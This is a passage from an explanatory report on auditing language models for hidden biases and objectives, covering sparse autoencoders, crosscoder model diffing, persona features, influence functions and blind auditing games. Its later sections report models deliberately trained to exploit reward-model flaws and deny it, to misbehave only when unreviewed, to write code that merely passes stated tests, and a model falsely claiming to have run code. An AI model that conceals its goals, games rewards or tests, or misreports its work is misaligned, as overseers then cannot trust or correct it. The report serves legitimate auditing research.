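| 34 million | 65 | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

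The training objective may explain this. In the peace talks example, the specific feature lowers the loss by 2λ each time such a passage occurs. Training minimizes the average loss over the text. If a concept occurs a thousandth as often, a feature that lowers the loss by the same amount each time reduces the average only a thousandth as much, so the limited space goes to features for more common concepts.

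An auditor's dictionary can therefore have the same bias as the corpus. Suppose text about invasions occurs once in 50,000 tokens, and text about governments quietly agreeing to pull back their guard posts occurs once in 50 million. The largest dictionary would almost certainly have a feature for invasions but probably none for quiet withdrawals. An auditor who read the features active during the ministry's request could conclude that the model represents only war, even if it also represents the peaceful option.

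The rebuilt activation can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but an auditor who searches the labels for a single New York City feature would not find one.

It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appears in the model's pretraining data or in the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues could not tell, because the two datasets were very similar. Training a new autoencoder on text that mentions rare concepts more often would help to separate the two. If features for the missing boroughs then appeared, the model must have represented them all along.

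### From a candidate to a tested explanation

An audit starts with a search for candidate features. Templeton and colleagues showed that how active a feature is is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. They gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels", and compared its scores for "sad" and "happy" as the next word. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the difference between the two scores, then checked the estimate by setting the feature to zero. The estimates and the measured effects had a correlation of 0.8.

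The two features with the largest effect represent sadness and a need to be alone. Of the three most active features, excluding those tied to the start of the text, one merely responds to the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be", and another to the word "alone".

The next step is to label each candidate, usually by having a language model describe the passages that activate it most strongly. One of Claude's features is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 passages that activate this feature, those that activated it strongly almost always matched the label, but many that activated it weakly did not. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* therefore warns that such names give a false sense of security, since the feature is usually active on material unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and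 colleagues had already noted in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, which makes the mismatch at weak ones less serious. They found it harder to measure the opposite error, in which a feature stays inactive on text that fits its label.

A label describes the text that activates a feature, so the auditor still has to test how the feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activates on mistakes in computer code, including misspelled variables in three programming languages and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Changing its strength had the effects expected of a feature that represents code errors. The model invented an error message for working code when the feature was held at three times its normal maximum, and setting it far below zero made the model respond to faulty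 code with the output the code would have produced without the bug.

Steering a feature to ten times its maximum activation takes a model outside its normal range. At that strength, the bridge feature made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows what the feature can cause but is little evidence of its effect at ordinary levels. An auditor who wants to know whether a feature influences the ministry's model should start by removing the feature, because that measures how much it contributed to the decision the model actually made.

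### Comparing two models

No auditor can test millions of features one by one. Model diffing narrows the search to features that one model has and another lacks, much as a programmer reviews only the lines of code that have changed. When the models have different designs, their activations have different lengths and directions, so the auditor cannot directly subtract one model's activations from the other's.

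A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models at once. It reads the activations of models A and B on the same text and computes a single set of feature activities, but each feature has one direction for rebuilding A's activation and another for rebuilding B's. Training lowers the average of

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ × (sum over i of f_i × (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖))

A feature belongs mainly to A if its direction for A is long and its direction for B is close to zero.

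In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why crosscoders tend to miss the differences between models that they are meant to find. Suppose a feature lowers the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each model that has it. The net benefit is 4 if both models have the feature and 2 if only one does. When the crosscoder has room for a limited number of features, training therefore favors shared ones. A feature for one model is learned only if it covers more cases, which makes it vague. In the researchers' comparisons, such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text.

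In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) avoid this competition by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their dedicated feature crosscoder reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for model A and 5% for model B, and both models share the rest. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's reserved features and the shared ones. Training therefore puts no pressure on A's reserved features to be useful in B.

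They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 100 of which belonged to only one model. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of these than the standard one, but usually also mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit because an auditor can discard a false alarm later but may never learn of a feature the tool missed.

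For real models, the researchers ran the same 100 million tokens, half from FineWeb and half from chatbot conversations, through both. Models often split text into tokens differently. For example, one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The researchers therefore matched stretches of text and compared the activations on the last token of each.

### A Chinese and an American feature

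The first comparison was between two open models of about 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the American company Meta. Among Qwen's reserved features, the researchers found one that they call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment, and among Llama's, one that they call American exceptionalism. To test them, they added each feature's direction d to the activation at every token:

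x′ = x + α × s × d

Here s is the highest activity the feature reached in the training text, so α = 1 adds the feature at that level and a negative α suppresses it.

Qwen normally refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. It answered when the researchers suppressed the CCP feature and produced propaganda when they strengthened it. Across 30 questions on sensitive subjects, Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers as more aligned with the Chinese government when they strengthened the feature (positive α) and less aligned when they suppressed it (negative α). The text remained coherent in both cases. Strengthening the American feature turned Llama's balanced answers into assertions of American superiority.

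However, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that suppressing the American feature had no notable effect. The CCP feature, or something close to it, helps to produce Qwen's ordinary refusals. The American feature can produce boasting, but there is no evidence that it affects Llama's ordinary answers. Those answers were already balanced, so there may have been little bias to remove. A better test would use questions on which Llama already favours the United States.

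The text that activates the CCP feature also doesn't fully support its name. Claude's label, based on that text, was "Terms and phrases related to Chinese human rights issues, political dissent" and persecution. Strengthening the feature made the model defend the government, although one might expect a feature for those subjects to make it talk about dissidents. One explanation is that the feature represents a sensitive subject and that later layers respond to it with refusal or official language. An auditor who had read only the label might have taken the feature as a sign that the model was open about human rights.

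Amplifying narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad made Qwen state official positions when the researchers asked only "What's on your mind?" Suppressing these features had no interpretable effect. Four other politically interesting features, including one for the origins of COVID-19 in Qwen and one for Native American history in Llama, did not clearly steer the models in either direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these four features reflect details of broader features and have no independent influence.

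Earlier research on censorship in a DeepSeek model had led the researchers to expect ideological features. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, they unexpectedly found a feature that controls GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, most of which it invented, and strengthening it made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the best evidence that model diffing can reveal something the auditor was not looking for.

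None of this establishes where the features came from. The CCP feature might reflect state-coordinated text in the pretraining data, like the text Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, or deliberate training to refuse certain questions. Checking for the same feature in Qwen's base model would be a first step towards finding out. Half of the dictionary's data came from an English corpus, so it could easily be missing features that matter mainly when Qwen reads Chinese, the language in which Waight and colleagues found the most favourable answers.

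### Thousands of candidates, few of them important

The comparison of Qwen and Llama produced far too many candidates to check by hand, so Claude Opus 4.1 labelled them and flagged those that might relate to harm, such as discrimination, censorship, violence or deception.

| Stage | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Live | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Live and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
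| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Political features with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

Of the 602 flagged features, 429 concern violence, hacking or sexual content, and many have close equivalents in the other model's reserved part. Both models refuse harmful requests in similar ways, so these features are probably either false alarms or different internal mechanisms for the same behaviour.

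The standard for "interpretable" is also modest. A feature met it if Claude, given the feature's label and 20 passages, could at least 80% of the time tell the ten that activated the feature most strongly from the ten chosen at random. A label as broad as "China" would probably pass for a feature about Chinese dissidents.

The researchers checked whether features were exclusive to one model by learning a direct translation from that model's activations to the other's. They steered the first model with the original feature and the second with the translated one, and Claude rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. The main political features all scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, leap years and the web software Django, and both models probably have a concept of hiking trails. Another feature made Llama describe itself as a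 floating island resort, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This feature also scored the maximum of 5, though the translation may simply have failed.

Claude wrote the labels, tested them, chose which features to examine and judged the steering, although the researchers checked 25 of its similarity ratings. A blind spot in Claude could therefore affect every stage. The choice of question also matters, because a model asked to flag harmful content might well miss a feature labelled "military logistics", even if that feature made the audited model prefer force to mediation.

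### Dictionaries that disagree

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can end with different features. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder on Qwen and Llama three times, changing only the random starting numbers. They also trained two versions with smaller reserved parts.

| Feature | Found in the three identical runs | Found in all five runs |
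|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 3 | 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 | 4 |
| Chinese lending abroad (Qwen) | 2 | 3 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 | 2 |
| Falun Gong (Qwen) | 1 | 1 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | 1 | 1 |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic describes the results for the two main features as "reasonably consistent", but even the CCP feature differs slightly between runs. In one run its label concerns Chinese dissidents and human rights, and in another it concerns authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. The researchers matched features by what they appeared to mean.

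A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a particular feature, three runs will all miss it 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.30). The rates in the table come from too few runs to be precise, but they suggest that an auditor should train several dictionaries and report how many contained each feature. Training one of these crosscoders took about a day on a single chip, so repeating the training is practical for models of this size.

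### Personas and the text that activates them

Some features seem to represent a kind of character. Researchers found them while studying emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in many others (OpenAI, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, 2025). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found the effect under a range of training conditions and used sparse autoencoders to look for its cause.

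In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers found that one feature was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. The appendix explains why they named it the "toxic persona". The pretraining documents that activate it most strongly are quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, the ones that activate it most are meant to give the assistant a different persona. Because the feature so often appears with distinct characters, the researchers believe it represents a simulated character rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

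Strengthening this feature explains only part of the effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the 1,000 features that fine-tuning had weakened most. Restoring some of them made misaligned models behave well again, but suppressing many of the same features in the original model did little to make it misbehave. As with the American feature in Llama, strengthening a feature can have a much larger or smaller effect than suppressing it, so an auditor needs to test both.

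*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four open models. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%, and lowered the rate in misaligned models almost to its original level. The researchers then searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm.

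This links a feature that affects behaviour to a recognisable kind of text. It fits what Tice and colleagues suspect, that a model learns from stories how an AI might behave, and suggests that stories about human villains may also contribute. Their filter for documents about AI would have left most of those stories in the corpus. But the text that activates a feature may not be the text that created it. A feature learned from news reports of cruelty would presumably still activate on a villain in a novel.

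### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A much simpler comparison works when the auditor has a model from before and after fine-tuning, since both versions have the same design. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

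δ_j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before) at token j

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the differences revealed its subject. When the researchers added δ to the activations of a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, it answered unrelated requests with recipes. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added δ, it wrote about a cozy cat café drink.

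They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models by giving the results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad purpose of 91% of them. An agent that could only question the models identified 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the details largely right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

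Minder and colleagues treat the result partly as a warning. All the documents in a narrow dataset share a subject, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time, even where it is irrelevant. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represents the subject with the original model's, the models predicted the fine-tuning text less accurately. Two of three models also predicted ordinary web text more accurately, which is a sign of overfitting.

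Mixing other text into the training data made the traces much harder to read. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent scored high enough on average to be credited with finding the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. In some cases the models also learned the intended facts less well. Ordinary training for conversation left few traces or none. The method is useful to an auditor who suspects that someone has fine-tuned a model for one purpose, but it probably would not reveal a bias the model picked up gradually from a varied corpus. Success in finding planted biases may therefore overstate how well an audit would find natural ones.

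### Reading the margin between two values

Finding features for harm and helpfulness does not show which will take priority when they conflict. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tried to read this priority directly from the model's activations. They wrote 379 requests that set one value against another, such as asking how to remove a wasps' nest without professional help. In most tests, a sentence in the prompt stated which value should come first. A second model, Kimi K2.6, scored how well each response preserved each value on a scale from 0 to 100, and Che and Wu tried to predict the difference between the two scores.

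Each of the ten values i has a number λ_i, called its loading. In the simplest version, all conflicts share one direction u in the activation space, and the predicted margin between values i and j is

m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j) × (u · h)

where h is the activation. With invented loadings of 0.5 for harmlessness and −0.4 for helpfulness, an activation with u · h = 2 gives a margin of 1.8 in favour of harmlessness. If u · h = −1, the margin is −0.9 and helpfulness should win. The margins add up, so that m_ij + m_jk = m_ik, just as differences in utility do in a behavioural audit.

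This lets researchers predict a conflict between two values without any examples of it. Che and Wu left out one pair of values at a time, estimated the loadings from the other pairs and predicted the missing one. Across five models, the average accuracy score was between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they steered Qwen2.5-7B along the predicted directions, the difference between the two values' scores moved by 42.8 points on average. Directions fitted to the pair itself moved it by 59.0 points, and random directions moved it by 3.2.

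The simple version also implies that the loadings fix the order of all ten values for any given activation, and that a change in the sign of u · h can only reverse the whole order. This strong claim is plausible for conflicts between helping the user and holding back, where the method worked best. The method worked less well for conflicts between two protective values. For honesty against privacy, loadings estimated from ten pairs put the values in the wrong order in 88% of repeated samples for one model. The shared direction may therefore represent something close to caution. Most of the predictive signal remained after the researchers removed the direction for refusing, so the shared direction represents more than refusal.

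For implicit priorities, the most relevant test used requests with no instruction about which value to prioritize. Che and Wu trained the method on prompts with instructions, then applied it to these plain requests, reading the activations before the model began its response. The method scored between 0.73 and 0.79, while a classifier given only the text scored between 0.47 and 0.54. Activations thus contain early information, not obvious from the request, about which value the model will prioritize. With the full response available, the advantage over the text classifier shrank, in one case to 0.004.

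The auditor has to name the conflicting values before using the method. Che and Wu also wrote all the requests themselves, used only one model as judge and steered only one layer of one model. The ministry could in principle measure a margin between deterrence and avoiding escalation in the same way, but it would first have to collect and score responses to many disputes in which the two conflict.

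### Removing an unwanted feature

An auditor who knows which feature causes a problem can try to fix it by deleting that feature. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed a method for this, SHIFT, in their 2024 paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It is meant for cases where the training data cannot separate the right feature from a shortcut because both always predict the same label.

Researchers trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender and still make few mistakes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affected the classifier's answers. They read the text that activated each feature and set to zero the ones they judged to be about gender. On new biographies with equal numbers of men and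 women in each profession, the classifier relied much more on profession and much less on gender. This method required no biographies of male nurses or female professors for training, whereas rebalancing the data would have required some.

Tim Hua objected in 2025 that this test was too easy. Biographies reveal gender mostly through a few words, such as "he", "she" and first names. Hua found that removing features at the start of the model, where it has processed little more than the individual words, was enough to correct the classifier. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training also worked, and doesn't require an autoencoder.

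SHIFT may also work on more abstract features, but testing it on the biographies cannot establish this. The association between border disputes and war is a harder case because it does not depend on a handful of words. In the experiment with the months, the circle survived the deletion of every direct link between the months because so many other words carried the same information. A convincing test of SHIFT would use a similar shortcut, such as one based on a report's point of view, and would first confirm that deleting words from the text does not remove it.

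## Tracing behaviour to training data and testing audits on planted biases

An interpretability audit can show that a feature affects a model's answers, but not which training documents produced it. Auditors with access to the training data can search it for text that resembles an answer, or estimate how much each document influenced the answer. Without that access, they can at best estimate how often terms occur in the corpus, as described earlier, which doesn't identify specific documents.

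### Searching the corpus for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches all the training data of the open OLMo models while the user waits. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
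2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score based on shared words, which gives rare words more weight.

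The search is fast because the index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The tool looks up where part of an answer would fall in this order and checks the two neighbouring entries, one of which must contain the longest match. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

This is useful for checking facts but much less useful for explaining a recommendation. When a model's output includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open the matching pages and judge whether they are reliable. If the ministry's model's output recommends sending troops "to restore deterrence along the border", the tool may find ten articles with that phrase. But the model may have learned the wording from those articles and the preference for troops from thousands of others that share no phrase with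 the answer. Liu and colleagues caution that a match is not evidence of a causal effect.

Exact matching can also miss a true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool fell far behind another tracing method because each renamed variable breaks the match.

### How influence functions work

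Influence functions estimate what would happen if a developer removed one training example, z, and trained the model again. The result of interest is the change in the model's penalty on a query, z′, such as the recommendation to send troops. Retraining a large model once for every document is impossible, so researchers approximate the change from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

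I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example, a list showing how a small change in each weight would change the penalty on that example.
- ∇L(z′) is the same list for the query.
- H is the Hessian, a table that records how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves as the weights change.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. It converts the example's pull on the weights into an estimate of how far they would move without it.

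A positive score means that removing z would raise the penalty on z′, so z made the output more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in the penalty.

A model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), and two documents have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Without the Hessian, their scores are 2 and 1. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, the scores become 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2, which reverses the ranking. The rest of the training data strongly constrains the first weight, so removing the first document would make little difference.

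The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. GradSim, the simplest approximation, leaves out the curvature that the Hessian measures. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how compressed gradients vary together, and K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices.

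Even the exact formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would lower the penalty, and developers usually stop earlier. Removing a single example is also a questionable test, because the result depends heavily on chance differences between training runs and can miss the effect of a group of documents that all teach the same thing.

### Testing influence estimates by retraining

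Sindlinger and colleagues checked the estimates against models whose training data they controlled. They trained one small model on a full dataset and another on the same data without any sentences they could find that had a particular property, such as a certain grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, a good method should rank the removed sentences as influential.

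With the best method for each construction, between 30% and 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For facts, the share was at most 35%. BM25, which does not use the model, found the relevant sentences every time for reflexives such as "himself", although the influence methods did better on most of the other tests. The set-up was favourable because the researchers compared a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, and an auditor rarely has such a pair.

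Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences that seemed to teach the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models must have learned many of the right answers from other text. The months experiment described earlier had a similar result.

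Tests on larger models have had similar results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion weights. It found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. The estimates may still be right, since a document can influence an answer without stating it. But without retraining, nobody can tell a surprising true influence from an error.

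Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that a fact is harder to trace to its sources when more documents teach it. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. TRAK, another influence method, found about 90% of the sources when each fact had one document and under 10% when it had 50. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A bias learned from the news is therefore likely to be hard to trace, because it will usually have far more than 50 sources.

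Part of the problem lies in the usual penalty, −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)):

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If a model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the words that express a well-learned fact add almost nothing to the document's score. The share of sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, when the score used the log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens.

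The researchers then removed the highest-ranked documents from a separate collection of facts and retrained the model. Removing the documents chosen by standard TRAK reduced factual accuracy by 8%, and removing those chosen with the log-odds reduced it by 40%. Unlike any measure of similarity, this experiment provides evidence of cause. Experiments by Waight and colleagues with Chinese news and by Tice and colleagues with text about AI provide the same kind of evidence for whole categories of text.

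Since attribution methods can disagree, an auditor should choose one before seeing the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility of someone picking whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset.

### The blind auditing game

Researchers can also test a whole audit by training a known bias into a model and checking whether auditors can find and explain it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which imitate human ratings and score a model's answers during training. The team invented 52 flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong.

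The team first trained the model on generated documents, including news articles and research abstracts, that reported these flaws as fact. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for keeping quiet about it when questioned. Afterwards the model also exploited the five flaws left out of the reward training, as well as new ones described only in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general tendency to do what reward models supposedly rate highly, not just 47 separate habits.

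Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 described the flaws. The fourth could only query the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the flaws.

| Team | Access | Route | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
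| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours, then sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders allowed | Prefilling, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never discovered it | Over 14 | Over 70 |

One member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. The text that most strongly activated one of them included the generated documents. Team 2 reached a similar feature less directly, after first cataloguing the model's odd habits. Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. At about the same time, the team found the documents through an invented name that recurred in the generated text. A real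 corpus would be unlikely to contain such a clue.

Team 1's speed is weaker evidence for interpretability than it appears, because Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search could have replaced the autoencoder. When a small, separate language model ranked documents by how close they were in meaning to Team 1's sentence, one of the generated documents came 20th. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the search started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. Simple searches from such examples usually failed because the documents described the behaviour and did not resemble examples of it.

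Access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the weights, which Team 3 never used. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and could not rule out that the developers had trained each one separately. It could in principle have found the answer, since the model would describe the flaws to anyone who asked about the Oxford study. The game had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so it cannot establish how much each kind of access helps.

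### AuditBench

Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some copies on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained every copy not to confess, either on examples of good answers alone or, more effectively, on good and bad answers together. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

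The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in most of them it had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0 |
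| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6 |
| None | 35.5 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools use only the audited model's inputs and outputs, and a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts for them at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

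How the model was trained affected success as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, probably because a model that continues plain text tends to reproduce the kind of document it was trained on. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

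Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group and lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. These results reflect the agent's ability as much as the usefulness of the tools. In one case, the planted behaviour was writing code that only passes the stated test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might have connected the features to the behaviour. Unlike Minder and colleagues' agent, this one also had no tool for comparing a model with its original version.

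Allowing ten guesses also makes an audit look more useful than it is, because a ministry that receives ten suspicions, one of them correct, still has to find out which one it is.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test how easily the model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a random share p of the trainable weights, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the tendency should need less change to show it openly. Their measure is

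R = (strength of the behaviour after training the share p) ÷ (strength after training all of them)

The auditor compares R with its value for a similar model or an unrelated behaviour. If the share is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, every model learns it and the difference disappears.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five.

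They then checked whether 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B clearly showed their documented tendencies, before testing the new method on them. A model passed if it showed the behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and did so at least 20 percentage points more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to show flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia. The new method distinguished all seven models that passed from ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though its training examples were merely related to the planted behaviours.

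The failures show that the "known answer" in such tests needs checking, because an auditor who misses a planted behaviour that hardly ever appears may have overlooked very little. The six models may still have their planted behaviours. A model trained to flatter, for example, could fail simply because the ordinary model flatters too. The failures also do not invalidate the success rates above, which come from the larger Llama models. But because Kane and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, their success on all seven does not show how well the method detects subtle tendencies.

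The method also worked on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B, which is known to express distress in long conversations, needed a smaller share of its weights to learn to do so openly than two comparable models did. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model.

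In both cases, the researchers knew what to look for. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour, does not reveal what triggers it, and has no established rate of false alarms. Kane and colleagues also did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### From planted biases to natural ones

A planted bias usually comes from a small part of the training data. In the blind game, documents stated the flaws outright, so an auditor who found one such document had nearly identified them. A model might instead learn a preference for military force from a million accurate reports spread across its corpus, none of which recommends sending troops. Marks and colleagues expect keyword searches to help little in such cases, and suspect that their autoencoder features were easier to find because the documents discussed the flaws explicitly.

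Influence functions have a similar problem. Suppose a million reports together raise the model's rate of recommending troops from 50% to 80%. If each contributes equally, removing one lowers the rate by 0.00003 percentage points, far less than the chance variation between two training runs. The auditor would have to remove the reports as a group, which means deciding beforehand which ones to include.

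Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such traces may also make the AuditBench models easier to audit. If a model learned a bias in pretraining, there may be no earlier version without the bias to compare it with.

Natural biases may be easier to detect than these tests suggest, though they may also be harder to trace to their source. The test models had been trained to conceal their behaviour, whereas a model that favours force because of its corpus has had no such training and may show the bias in ordinary answers. Comparing commercial models' answers about China across languages was enough to reveal their slant.

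While building AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues traced an unplanned behaviour to its source in the training data. An automated review of 11,060 audit transcripts had found that some models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. The error was in the secrecy training, where about 11% of the training pairs presented a user's message as the desired answer. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate of this behaviour in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The tracing succeeded because the behaviour had a single cause in a small dataset and the researchers could retrain the models.

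A harder and more realistic test would change the proportions of ordinary text in a corpus without adding documents that describe the intended behaviour. The test could use the two corpora of crisis accounts proposed earlier, one with mostly violent endings and one with mostly peaceful ones. Auditors who did not know how the corpora differed would have to find the difference in the models' advice and trace it to the accounts.
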